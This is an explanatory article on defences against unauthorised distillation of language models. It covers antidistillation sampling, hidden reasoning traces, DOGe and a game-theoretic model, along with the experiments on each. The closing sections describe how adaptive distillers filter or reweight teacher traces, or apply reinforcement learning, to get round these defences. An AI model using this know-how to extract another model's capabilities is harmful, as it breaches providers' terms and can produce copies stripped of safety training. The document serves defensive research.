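# Antidistillation sampling and hidden reasoning traces as defences against model distillation

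## Distillation, reasoning traces and the aims of a preventive defence

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models, usually to get a small, cheap model that keeps most of a large one's ability. The procedure works just as well on somebody else's model. When a developer sells access to a language model through an API (an application programming interface, through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives responses), every response can serve as training data. A rival can send thousands of prompts, save the responses and train a student on them. Providers forbid this in their terms of service. Distillation that breaks these terms is called unauthorised distillation, and companies also call it a "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation".

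Distillation became a bigger worry after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. Before answering, these models generate a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), a long step-by-step working that is very good training material. A copy made this way costs a fraction of the original. It may also lack the original's safeguards. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that distillation often fails to carry over a teacher's safety training. By September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and two other agencies had issued an advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by companies based in China.

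### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives 70% to "Canberra", 20% to "Sydney" and 10% to "a". At τ = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 they become 91%, 7% and 2%, and at τ = 2 they become 52%, 28% and 20%. As τ approaches 0, the chance of picking the most likely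 token approaches 100%. Always picking that token is called greedy sampling.

Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so a bad token early on can spoil what follows. This matters for any defence that interferes with sampling. If every token had a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the solution, a 1,000-token trace would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Real models often notice and repair their mistakes, so more traces would succeed than this suggests, but small disturbances still add up over a long trace.

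### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, and noticed that the probabilities a good classifier gives to the wrong classes carry information. A photograph of a BMW has a tiny chance of being classified as a garbage truck, but that is still many times more likely than its being classified as a carrot. So they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, in addition to the correct label. They trained at a high temperature, which enlarges the tiny probabilities enough for the student to learn from them.

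On the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. After one correction to the student's bias against the class it had never seen, it misread only 14 of the 1,010 test images of a 3. Everything it had learned about the shape of a 3 came from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

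Customers of commercial language models now rarely get these probabilities. Token probabilities were widely available early on, but many providers have since restricted them because of the extraction risk (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026). A distiller who has only the text sees one token drawn from the distribution at each position. Averaged over many draws at temperature 1, training on these tokens pushes the student in the same direction as training on the full distribution. Each draw gives only a noisy estimate, but a distiller can compensate by collecting more samples.

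The usual method for training on text is supervised fine-tuning. The distiller collects prompts, records the teacher's response to each one, and adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that fix how it behaves) to make the recorded responses more probable. For a prompt q and a response of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the training minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, work out what each token contributes. A token the student already expects, with p close to 1, changes the weights hardly at all, while an unexpected one forces a large correction. The data requirement is modest. Earlier work that they cite found tens of thousands of reasoning traces enough to give a student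 comparable reasoning ability.

Reinforcement learning does not use text from a teacher. The model generates many responses to a question whose answer a program can check, and training makes the correct responses more probable and the incorrect ones less so. This takes a great deal of computing power and can reinforce only what the model already produces occasionally. Distillation can supply solutions that the student would almost never have reached alone. That is one reason many developers run distillation first and reinforcement learning after it, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*.

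### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

For example, a problem might ask for the cost of 60 pens from a shop that sells them in packs of 12 at £3 a pack and takes 10% off any order above £10. The answer alone is £13.50. A reasoning trace would give the steps: 60 divided by 12 is 5 packs; 5 times £3 is £15; £15 is above £10, so the discount applies; 10% of £15 is £1.50; £15 less £1.50 is £13.50.

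A student that trains on the bare answer gets only one correction from this question, towards "£13.50". Many procedures would produce that figure, and most would give the wrong answer for the next customer, who wants 36 pens and gets no discount. A student that trains on the trace gets a correction at every step, and each step is a small operation that comes up again in many other problems. A student that has seen only bare answers will also tend to give bare answers, so it has to do all the arithmetic at once. Ding and colleagues point out that a model can do only so much computation per token, so without intermediate steps it can solve only problems of limited complexity.

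In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared students trained with and without the teacher's working. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba, and the training set had 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general instructions. A student trained on the full responses scored 67.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A student trained on only the final answers scored 31.4%, well below the same model's score before distillation. On a set of 164 Python problems, the student scored 93.9% without the explanations and 91.5% with them, perhaps because a program contains its own working.

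The 31.4% figure probably overstates the effect. Jiang also scored the stripped responses as a customer would receive them, and the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished response should not change whether its final answer is correct. It seems that either the stripping step also lost or corrupted many of the answers, or the scoring program failed to recognise them, so some of the student's decline may come from bad answers rather than missing reasoning. The experiment also used only one pair of models, from one family. The direction of the result is believable, but a second experiment is needed to establish its size.

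Jiang ran the teacher with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so the worked solution that disappeared had been part of the visible response. A provider that hides the reasoning trace normally still returns an explained answer, and a student can train on that explanation too.

### Prevention and its three levers

Preventive defences aim to stop a model from being copied, or to make the copy poor. Detection aims to prove the copying afterwards, typically with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that an investigator can look for. A watermark may support a lawsuit or a ban, but it doesn't weaken the student trained on the marked text.

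A provider can try to prevent distillation in three ways. First, it can alter the reasoning trace so that a person can still follow it but a student model learns badly from it. Antidistillation sampling does this by shifting the next-token distribution towards tokens that should harm the student, while other methods rewrite the trace once it is complete. Second, the provider can withhold the trace, with or without showing a summary in its place. A trace that is generated but not shown is called hidden reasoning. Third, it can limit access through caps on accounts and request rates, or by refusing whole regions and topics.

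Altering and withholding apply to one response at a time, and the provider seldom knows who is asking. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who wants the steps of a proof and a distiller who wants the same steps as training data. If the provider removes a step, both lose it. By limiting access, the provider can in principle distinguish the two, because a distiller has to request so much, but this is harder when the distiller spreads the requests over many accounts.

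### History: perturbed classifier outputs

Spoiling a teacher's outputs as a defence predates language-model products and began with image classifiers that returned a probability for each class. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) uses the fact that an ordinary customer reads the probabilities while a thief computes a training update from them. The defence alters the probabilities, within a fixed limit, to turn the thief's update as far as possible from its proper direction. The defender cannot see the thief's model, so it computes the gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights) on a stand-in, an early form of what later work calls a proxy student. Surprisingly, a randomly initialised stand-in worked best. On MNIST the defence cut the stolen model's accuracy by 30 to 53% while lowering the defender's own by 1 to 2%. On a harder set of bird photographs,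 it cut the stolen model's accuracy by 13 to 28%. The paper also tests the simplest form of withholding, returning only the top label. Against the strongest attack, this reduced the stolen model's accuracy by 0.2% on one easy dataset and by up to 23.4% on the birds.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, built the defence into the teacher's training. Their "Nasty Teacher" learns to rank the correct class first while making its other probabilities as different as possible from those of a normal network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one such teacher scored 77.42%, against 77.44% for its normal twin. A small student that scored 71.17% with no teacher reached 74.24% with the normal one and only 64.49% with the nasty one. Another student scored only 3.45% with a nasty teacher. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues later reported in *Distilling the Undistillable*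 that they could extract the Nasty Teacher's knowledge. The defence also works by corrupting the probabilities a teacher returns, so it does not apply when a provider returns only text.

### Yardsticks

A defence protects the teacher from distillation but can also make it less useful to ordinary customers. The main measure of this harm is teacher utility, usually taken as the defended teacher's accuracy on a benchmark. Jiang expresses the loss as 1 minus the ratio of the defended score to the undefended one, so 0 means no loss and 1 means the defended teacher scores zero.

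Benchmark accuracy does not measure all of the harm, because a trace can be garbled or missing while the final answer stays correct. The trace's usefulness to a human reader therefore has to be measured separately. Ding and colleagues approach this in three ways: they count how many fragments of the original trace survive in the altered one, compare the meaning of the two with a separate model, and ask people which version is more informative. Even the last method measures only people's impressions, and finding out whether a reader can still catch an error in the reasoning would take a different test.

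On the protection side the measure is the student's score, which means little without something to compare it with. Three baselines matter here:

- The student before it has trained on the teacher at all. If the defended student scores no higher than this, the distiller has gained nothing.
- The student after training on clean, undefended traces. The gap down from this score is the damage that the defence has done.
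- The student after reinforcement learning alone. A distiller with enough computing power has this option without touching the teacher, so the teacher's text is worth only what it adds on top.

Many published results use only the clean-trace comparison, which can mislead in either direction. Jiang's measure of protection is the defended student's score divided by the clean student's. For the small student above, this is 64.49 divided by 74.24, or 0.87, which looks like mild damage. But the normal teacher had raised the student's score by only about 3 points, while the nasty teacher left it nearly 7 points below its score without distillation. In other cases, a defence takes many points off the student's score, but the student still ends up far better than it started.

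The score also depends on how hard the distiller tries. Libon and colleagues propose that every test specify a query budget (how many requests the distiller can make), a data budget (how many distinct prompts it has) and an interface profile (what the API accepts and returns). With more queries than prompts, a distiller can ask the same question repeatedly and keep the best response. They don't count anything the distiller does on its own computers against these budgets, since no provider can control it. Most tests so far have assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the response. A serious rival would be an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the data collection or training to get round it. The interface also varies by product and date. DeepSeek lets a customer write the opening words of the model's response, while Anthropic removed that feature starting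 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

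## Antidistillation sampling: the method and its first results

Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher picks each token without changing its weights. At every position, a smaller model estimates how much each candidate token would harm a student. Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released the first version of their paper in April 2025 and published an expanded one at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Both versions use the same main models, but the expanded one adds a third benchmark and examines small losses of teacher accuracy more closely.

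### The two aims

Savani and colleagues' first aim, non-distillability, is that a student trained on the altered text should do worse on a chosen task than one trained on the teacher's normal text. Their second aim, nominal utility, is that the sampled tokens should remain probable under the teacher's normal distribution.

Both definitions are somewhat loose. Non-distillability requires only that the student end up worse than a clean copy would, but the same passage adds the much stricter condition that training on the altered tokens should not improve the student at all. Nominal utility is a condition on probabilities, while the experiments measure accuracy, which can stay high even when the trace is garbled.

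### The proxy student and the downstream loss

The defender has no access to the real student, so Savani and colleagues use a proxy student in its place, as Orekondy and colleagues did for image classifiers. In the main experiments, the proxy is Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights.

The defender also has to choose a task to protect and a way to score the proxy on it. The score is the downstream loss, ℓ, which is higher for a worse proxy. To compute it, Savani and colleagues set aside the last 30% of a benchmark's training questions, have the teacher answer them normally, and measure how improbable the resulting traces are under the proxy. The loss therefore measures how badly the proxy predicts good reasoning, not how many questions it answers correctly. The defence assumes that a student that predicts good reasoning badly will also solve fewer problems.

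### The derivation

Take a trace that has reached the tokens x₁ … xₜ, and a candidate x for the next position. If the proxy trained on x, one step of supervised fine-tuning would move its weights from θ to

θ⁺ = θ + η ∇ log p(x | x₁ … xₜ; θ)

Here p is the probability that the proxy gives to x, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The step makes x more probable. It also shifts everything else the proxy does, including its performance on the protected task, where the loss changes by

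Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(x) is positive, training on x would make the proxy worse at the task, which is what the defender wants. Savani and colleagues therefore add Δ to the teacher's own score for each token:

new probability of x = (1/Z) exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λ Δ(x) )

In this rule, p_T is the teacher's probability, τ is the temperature, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight λ sets the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling. The paper calls Δ a penalty because it penalises distillability, but a positive Δ makes a token more likely.

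Running this rule directly is infeasible because, at each position, it requires computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, then measuring ℓ again over the whole reference set. A Qwen model has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token trace would take about 150 million gradients. Savani and colleagues avoid this computation in two steps.

The first move is to make the training step very small. Dividing Δ by η changes nothing that matters, because it scales every token's penalty equally and λ can absorb the factor. As η shrinks towards 0, the ratio approaches

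Δ(x) / η → ⟨ ∇ℓ(θ), ∇ log p(x | x₁ … xₜ; θ) ⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list is the direction in which the task loss rises fastest, and the other is the direction in which training on x would push the weights. The inner product is positive when the two point broadly the same way, in which case learning x makes a model worse at the task.

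The gradient of ℓ, written g, does not depend on x, so the defender can compute it once, before serving any customer. This avoids measuring ℓ repeatedly, but the defender still has to compute one gradient per candidate token.

The second move uses the fact that an inner product is symmetric. The same number gives the rate at which ℓ changes when the weights move along x's training step, and also the rate at which log p(x) changes when the weights move along g. The latter is far cheaper to compute. The defender moves the proxy's weights a short distance ε along g and saves the result. One run of this copy on the text so far, known as a forward pass, gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at once. In the first version the estimate compares the moved copy with the original proxy:

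Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ) ] / ε

In the expanded version Savani and colleagues also give a centred form, which compares copies moved in opposite directions and is usually more accurate for the same ε:

Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

Either way the program needs two forward passes of the proxy per token and no gradients while it generates.

In the centred form, θ + εg is a slightly worse copy of the proxy, because g points towards a higher loss, and θ − εg is a slightly better one. The defence favours tokens to which the worse copy assigns a higher probability than the better copy does. In *ADS-C* (2026), a version for image classifiers, the same quantity measures whether the student would get worse if the probability it assigns to a given class rose slightly.

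A very small ε disappears in rounding because the experiments run the models in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A large ε breaks the assumption that the loss changes linearly. Savani and colleagues used 0.0001 in the first version and 0.01 in the later one, after measuring the error on Qwen2.5-3B, and they advise choosing ε separately for each model. Computing the inner product exactly gave similar results but slowed sampling about eightfold on their hardware.

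### The algorithm

The procedure has a preparation stage and a loop:

1. Run the teacher normally on the reference questions and save its traces.
2. Compute g on the proxy from those traces, once, and save the two shifted copies of the proxy.
3. For each new token, run the teacher and both copies on the text so far.
4. Take the difference between the copies' log-probabilities and divide by 2ε, which gives Δ̂ for every token in the vocabulary.
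5. Divide the teacher's log-probabilities by τ, add λΔ̂, rescale, draw a token, append it to the text, and return to step 3.

Because the teacher doesn't need retraining, a provider could switch the defence on for a product it has already released, and could in principle set λ higher for some accounts than for others.

### A worked example

In the problem about the cost of pens from the previous section, suppose the trace has reached "£15 is above £10, so" and only three tokens can follow: "subtract", "apply" and "add". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the proxy's two copies give the probabilities below. The numbers are invented, and the temperature is 1.

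| Next token | Teacher | Spoiled copy | Improved copy | Δ̂ | New probability, λ = 0.1 | New probability, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 0.60 | 0.4900 | 0.5100 | −2 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| apply | 0.30 | 0.2525 | 0.2475 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| add | 0.10 | 0.2576 | 0.2426 | +3 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

For "subtract", the log of 0.4900/0.5100 is −0.04, and dividing by 2ε = 0.02 gives −2. At λ = 0.1, its weight becomes 0.6 × e^(−0.2) = 0.491. The same calculation gives 0.332 and 0.135 for the other two. The three weights add up to 0.958, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

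At the lower weight, "subtract" is still the teacher's most likely choice, and the trace will probably continue as it would have anyway. At the higher weight, "subtract" becomes the least likely choice, and the wrong step, "add", is sampled nearly four times in ten instead of one in ten.

The effect also depends on how much more likely the teacher makes one token than another. The odds between two tokens change by a factor of e raised to λ times the difference in their penalties. Suppose the teacher gives 99% to a token with a penalty of −2 and 1% to one with a penalty of +3. At λ = 0.1 the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 60 to 1, a minor change. At λ = 0.5 they fall to about 8 to 1, so the second token appears 11% of the time. A low λ therefore mainly affects choices between tokens that the teacher rates about equally likely, while a high λ starts to disrupt steps that the teacher would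 have got right.

### What happens to the text

The expanded paper prints traces for three questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and pairs each with a trace from ordinary sampling at a high temperature. The percentages are the teacher's accuracy at each setting.

| Question | High temperature | Antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for a wallet | 80.5% (τ = 1.78): clear and correct | 82.0% (λ = 0.00248): correct, with a slip to "1000 minus 95" and a stray "beverage" |
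| Sales of paintings | 69.9% (τ = 1.90): readable, but swaps two quantities and gets $960 before the final response gives the correct $1,200 | 70.8% (λ = 0.00357): opens with "XML-Rpc" and repeated "fiber", declines to help, then solves the problem correctly |
| Beetles in a food chain | 27.9% (τ = 2.26): rambling, with broken words; correct answer | 28.4% (λ = 0.00650): long runs of repeated fragments and Chinese characters; correct answer |

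The paintings example shows a harm that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The trace contains no reasoning, but the final response works the problem out from the beginning and gets it right. A customer could not use the trace to check the working. The high-temperature trace contains a mistake, but a reader could find it. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, though later researchers also complained that the traces look garbled.

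Such odd words can get through even though the rule still includes the teacher's own probabilities, because the penalty has no upper limit and the vocabulary holds many thousands of unlikely tokens, any of which may have a large one. A token that the teacher rates at one in a million needs λΔ̂ to be about 14 higher than that of a near-certain token before the two are equally likely. Once a stray word is sampled, the teacher has to continue from it. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, which probably explains the runs of "fiber". By that point the tokens may again be probable under the teacher's normal distribution, given the text before them, so they can technically satisfy nominal utility while being useless to a reader.

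### How the experiments worked

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek made by distilling its larger R1. The proxy, which the defender uses as a guess at the student, was Qwen2.5-3B. The actual student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which belongs to a different model family and divides text into tokens differently. The proxy has to share the teacher's vocabulary because the sampling rule adds its scores to the teacher's token by token. The student can have any vocabulary because it is trained only on the finished text.

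The first version used GSM8K and MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes. The expanded version added MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many school and university subjects. For each benchmark, the teacher wrote traces for the first 70% of the training questions. The student trained on them four times with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Savani and colleagues searched systematically on MATH for the training settings that improved the student most, so their results don't come from testing against a weak distiller. However, they assumed that the distiller trains on the traces without altering them.

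Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with temperature sampling. Any noise makes a teacher less accurate and its text worse to learn from, so a defence is useful only if it lowers the student's accuracy more than plain noise does for the same loss of teacher accuracy. They ran the teacher over a range of temperatures, and separately over a range of λ with the temperature fixed at 0.6, and plotted the student's accuracy against the teacher's for both.

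They also needed a score for the student without distillation. The raw Llama-3.2-3B does very badly on these benchmarks, partly because it has not been shown the expected answer format. They put worked examples in its prompt, which makes the baseline fairer and makes it harder to push the distilled student below it.

### The trade-off curve

In the first version of the paper, temperature sampling brought the student below its undistilled score only after the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to about 20%. Antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at about 70%. A student that scores below its undistilled baseline meets the strong form of non-distillability, in which the distiller would have done better not to train on the traces. This is the paper's most impressive result, though it requires a large loss in the teacher's accuracy.

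The expanded version looks at the more practical case, where the teacher's performance drops very little. In one comparison, when the teacher fell from 90% to 89%, the student fell from 65% to 56%. Temperature sampling that lowered the teacher's performance equally did not hurt the student's.

For larger losses, the conference slides of Savani and colleagues show the student losing 30 points of accuracy when the teacher loses 15. Three separate plots also mark the student's loss when the teacher loses 5 points. The student loses about 20 points in one, about 10 in another and only about 3 in the third, where the teacher loses more than the student. A provider would not know in advance which kind of task its customers and people trying to distill its model would bring.

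Temperature may work so badly as a defence partly because it preserves the teacher's ranking of tokens. It flattens the distribution, but the best token remains the most likely, so a student that sees enough samples can still learn which it is. Antidistillation sampling can reverse the ranking, as it does for "subtract" and "add" in the worked example, and a student that sees more samples then learns the reversed ranking more thoroughly.

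Savani and colleagues tested whether the penalties carry information or only add noise. In what they call permutation sampling, they computed the usual penalties, then randomly shuffled them among the tokens and flipped their signs, which kept the size of the disturbance but removed its link to particular tokens. At the same teacher accuracy, this harmed the student less than the original method did, so it matters which tokens receive which penalties.

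### Transfer from the proxy to the real student

The derivation treats distillation as a single tiny step from the proxy's starting weights. A real student starts from different weights and takes hundreds of steps of ordinary size, ending up some way from the point where the defender computed g. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the harm carries over to a real student, so this had to be tested by experiment.

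The best evidence comes from the losses of a Llama student trained on poisoned traces. Its loss on those traces fell, as in any successful training run, while its loss on held-out normal traces rose. The student was learning what the teacher had written and getting worse at the task as a result, which is the effect the derivation predicts for the proxy. A distiller who watched only the training loss would see nothing wrong, but testing the student on a few fresh problems would quickly reveal the damage.

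Savani and colleagues also ran GSM8K with all the models from the Qwen family, and again with all of them from the Llama family, and got broadly similar results. The slides also show a smaller proxy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the same Llama student. In all of these tests, the proxy and the student were small models of about the same size. It is still unknown whether a 3-billion-weight proxy can predict what will harm a student a hundred times larger, which is probably the size a serious rival would be training.

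The evidence has not broadened much since. More than a year later, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) tested a newer defence with the same teacher, student and three benchmarks, using antidistillation sampling as the baseline. The shared setup makes the methods easy to compare, but much of the field's evidence still comes from one small teacher, tested mostly on mathematics.

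A provider that changes the proxy also has to search for λ again. *The Distillation Game* (2026), a later re-test with the same teacher and student, chose λ = 0.052 with the 3B proxy and then swapped in the 1.5B one. Teacher accuracy fell to 21.42%. Lowering λ to 0.027 brought it back to 81.56%, so a smaller proxy is usable with a new λ.

The same value of λ can have different effects in different experiments. The example traces in the original paper went from nearly normal to mostly nonsense between λ = 0.0025 and 0.0065, yet the re-test got usable text from the same teacher and proxy at a value about ten times higher. Javaheri and colleagues, who used the 3B proxy with a smaller teacher, chose 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18 as their low, medium and high settings. The size of g depends on details such as whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens, which may explain the gap. A provider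 can't copy λ from a paper and has to measure the teacher's accuracy at each setting.

### The cost in computing

The defence runs two forward passes of the proxy for every pass of the teacher, whatever the value of λ. The proxy in the experiments is about half the teacher's size, so this roughly doubles the computing needed to generate text. Judging by the number of weights, the 3B proxy adds about 86% to the work of a 7B teacher, and a 1.5B proxy would add about 43%. The provider must also keep both shifted copies of the proxy in memory beside the teacher.

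Doubling the cost of every response would be hard to justify commercially. The overhead shrinks as the teacher grows, since two passes through a 3B model add little to one pass through a model with hundreds of billions of weights. But a provider with a very large teacher would want the defence to work against large students, and if a small proxy doesn't approximate them well enough, the provider would need a larger one and lose the saving.

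Defending a classifier takes less extra computation than defending a reasoning model. *ADS-C* needs two small forward passes for each query, because the whole response is one set of probabilities, whereas a reasoning model has to repeat both passes for each of thousands of tokens.

### The choice of a task to protect

The penalty measures harm only on the task used to define ℓ. In the main experiments, the reference questions came from the same benchmark as the distiller's questions, so the defender in effect knew which subject the student would be trained on. Savani and colleagues note that the provider can choose ℓ very broadly, and that ℓ can take a lot of computation because the provider computes it only once. A provider could therefore build ℓ from a mixture of mathematics, programming, law and any other subject it wanted to protect.

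Computing g from a mixture of subjects, however, could produce a penalty that harms each skill less than a dedicated one would. The program uses a single direction, and the directions that damage programming and mathematics may differ. The original experiments did not test this, or whether a g computed from mathematics traces protects other subjects. The alternative is to use a separate pair of proxy copies for each subject, but this requires a way to identify the subject of each request, which a distiller could try to disguise.

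The method may be better suited to keeping a single dangerous skill from being distilled. Savani and colleagues mention safety as well as commercial protection, and a provider could build ℓ from that skill alone. It could then accept worse text on questions about the skill, provided that few honest customers asked them. Zico Kolter, who developed the method with Savani and colleagues, presented it along these lines in a talk in April 2025. According to the published summary, the technique is a possible tool for keeping sensitive capabilities inside closed systems with suitable safeguards, but it would need "some improvements" first and causes a "moderate" loss of text quality.

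### Whether a product could absorb the loss

"Moderate" is about right for the accuracy loss at the lighter settings but understates it at the heavier ones. If the undefended teacher scores about 90%, a teacher at 70% gets three questions in ten wrong instead of one. The result at 70% shows that the defence can make distillation useless to the student, but no provider would run that setting for the general public. Customers compare models on differences of a few points, and a rival without the defence would offer the better service.

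Lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% means about a tenth more errors, which a provider might well accept if it cared enough about preventing copying. Distillation works less well at this setting, but the student, at 56%, is probably still well ahead of its undistilled score, judging by the first version, where the teacher had to fall to about 70% before distillation stopped helping the student.

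These figures also assume a passive distiller. In *The Distillation Game*, filtering the traces before training let the student recover 2.58 points. With the 1.5B proxy and the retuned λ, an adaptive student beat a passive one by 11.92 points. That is more than the 9 points the defence gained in the original test for a one-point loss of teacher accuracy, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different proxies and settings.

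A benchmark score also understates what customers lose, since a stray word in a program or a contract is an error in the product itself. *The Distillation Game* argues for judging these defences on the quality of the trace for human readers and the cost of generation, as well as the two accuracy scores. Antidistillation sampling does well on the accuracy curve, which Savani and colleagues set out to improve, but much less well on trace quality and generation cost.

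They describe the work as a proof of concept, which seems fair. It showed that a defender can damage a student it has never seen, using only a small model and a change to the sampling rule. But the protection broke down when Javaheri and colleagues gave the student a round of reinforcement learning after distillation.

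## Later methods that change how the teacher generates text

Antidistillation sampling runs a proxy student beside the teacher for every token, and at its stronger settings it fills the trace with stray words. Later methods still use a small model to identify what makes text bad training data, but they aim to use less computation or produce cleaner text. DOGe (Defensive Output Generation) and conflict-aware logit adapters build the defence into the teacher during training. *The Distillation Game* still applies its defence token by token, but with a simpler calculation, and tests it against a distiller who adapts.

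### DOGe

The last layer of a language model is a large matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the next-token distribution. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain this one layer and leave the rest of the teacher unchanged. They collect the teacher's own responses to a set of questions, either GSM8K or a general-purpose collection called Tulu, and train on them with a combined loss:

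loss = L_SFT − λ · KL(P_teacher ‖ P_proxy)

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which keeps the teacher close to its normal responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Subtracting it pushes the teacher towards distributions unlike the proxy student's, and λ sets the strength of that push. Li and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign, but they describe training as maximising the divergence, which needs a minus. The divergence term applies only to tokens in the reasoning trace, so that the final answer stays correct.

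DOGe makes the teacher write less like a small proxy model but, unlike antidistillation sampling, does not estimate whether a token would harm a student. Li and colleagues assume that students learn well from text resembling the proxy's, so text far from it should teach them less. This is doubtful, because a student with the same weights as the proxy would learn nothing from text sampled from the proxy, since its updates would cancel out on average. A teacher is useful because it writes things the student would not. Moving it further from the proxy could make its text more instructive or less, so the case for DOGe depends on its experiments.

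The experiments used the same 7B teacher as Savani and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy. The defended teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH but lost 2.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. The students, with about a billion weights each, lost much more. Llama-3.2-1B fell by 12.9 points on GSM8K and 20.8 on MATH. Gemma-3-1B fell by 22.7 points on GSM8K and 39.0 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, even though the defensive training used only mathematics.

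Li and colleagues give two different baselines for the drop in the students' performance, and it is unclear which one the drop is measured from. One is a student distilled from the undefended teacher, and the other is the student before any distillation. The second would make the result far stronger, because distillation would have made the student worse.

After training, the teacher needs no proxy and runs at its normal speed. Because the defence is in the weights, it would also still work if the developer published them. However, its strength is hard to control. Protection was modest at λ = 0.00001 and strong at the default of 0.00003, but at 0.0001 the performance of both teacher and student fell close to zero. Each new value of λ requires another training run.

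The defence also visibly affects the text. Li and colleagues describe a typical defended trace as coherent but full of hesitation and redundant checking. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label samples as natural or unnatural, and it labelled 19% to 31% of them unnatural, depending on the benchmark. They did not report the same figure for the undefended teacher. Their prompt also counted wordiness and excessive checking as unnatural. Reasoning models often show both, so some of these labels may not be due to DOGe.

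*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* reruns DOGe with its official code and a student three times as large as the original, Llama-3.2-3B. In some runs, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 31%. In the usable runs, the teacher scored 83 to 87% and the student 55 to 57%, compared with 57.5% for a student of the ordinary teacher. In these runs, DOGe lowered the teacher's accuracy by several points but barely affected the student's. The paper proposes a rival method and uses a larger student, so the rerun doesn't conclusively refute the original figures, but it is a good reason to treat them with caution.

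### The Distillation Game

*The Distillation Game* models distillation as a contest in which the provider moves first. The provider starts with an undefended reference teacher and releases a teacher whose distribution stays within a divergence of ε from it, which limits the harm to customers. The distiller collects responses from the released teacher and decides how much weight to give each one in training. A second limit, ρ, caps how unevenly the distiller can weight the responses. At ρ = 0 the distiller is passive and gives every response equal weight.

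A function v(x, y) gives the value of response y to prompt x as training material. The distiller tries to maximise the average value of its weighted collection, and the provider tries to make that maximum as small as possible. For any fixed v, each side has a simple best move:

distiller's weight on y ∝ (released probability of y) × e^(ηv)

released probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y) × e^(−λv)

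The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the limits ρ and ε determine η and λ. If v measures how much training on a response would lower the student's loss on the protected task, the provider's formula gives the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. Each formula gives the best strategy against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. The paper proves that an optimal pair of strategies exists for the full game, but the defences it tests do not compute those strategies.

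The attack applies the distiller's formula at each training step. The distiller computes the gradient of the student's loss on a held-out set of solved problems, estimates how much training on each collected trace would reduce that loss, and gives the more helpful traces exponentially more weight. The defender uses nearly the same calculation, but the distiller can use the real student instead of a proxy and can repeat the calculation as the student changes. In this attack, the distiller sends no extra requests and edits no traces, so a more determined distiller could probably recover more.

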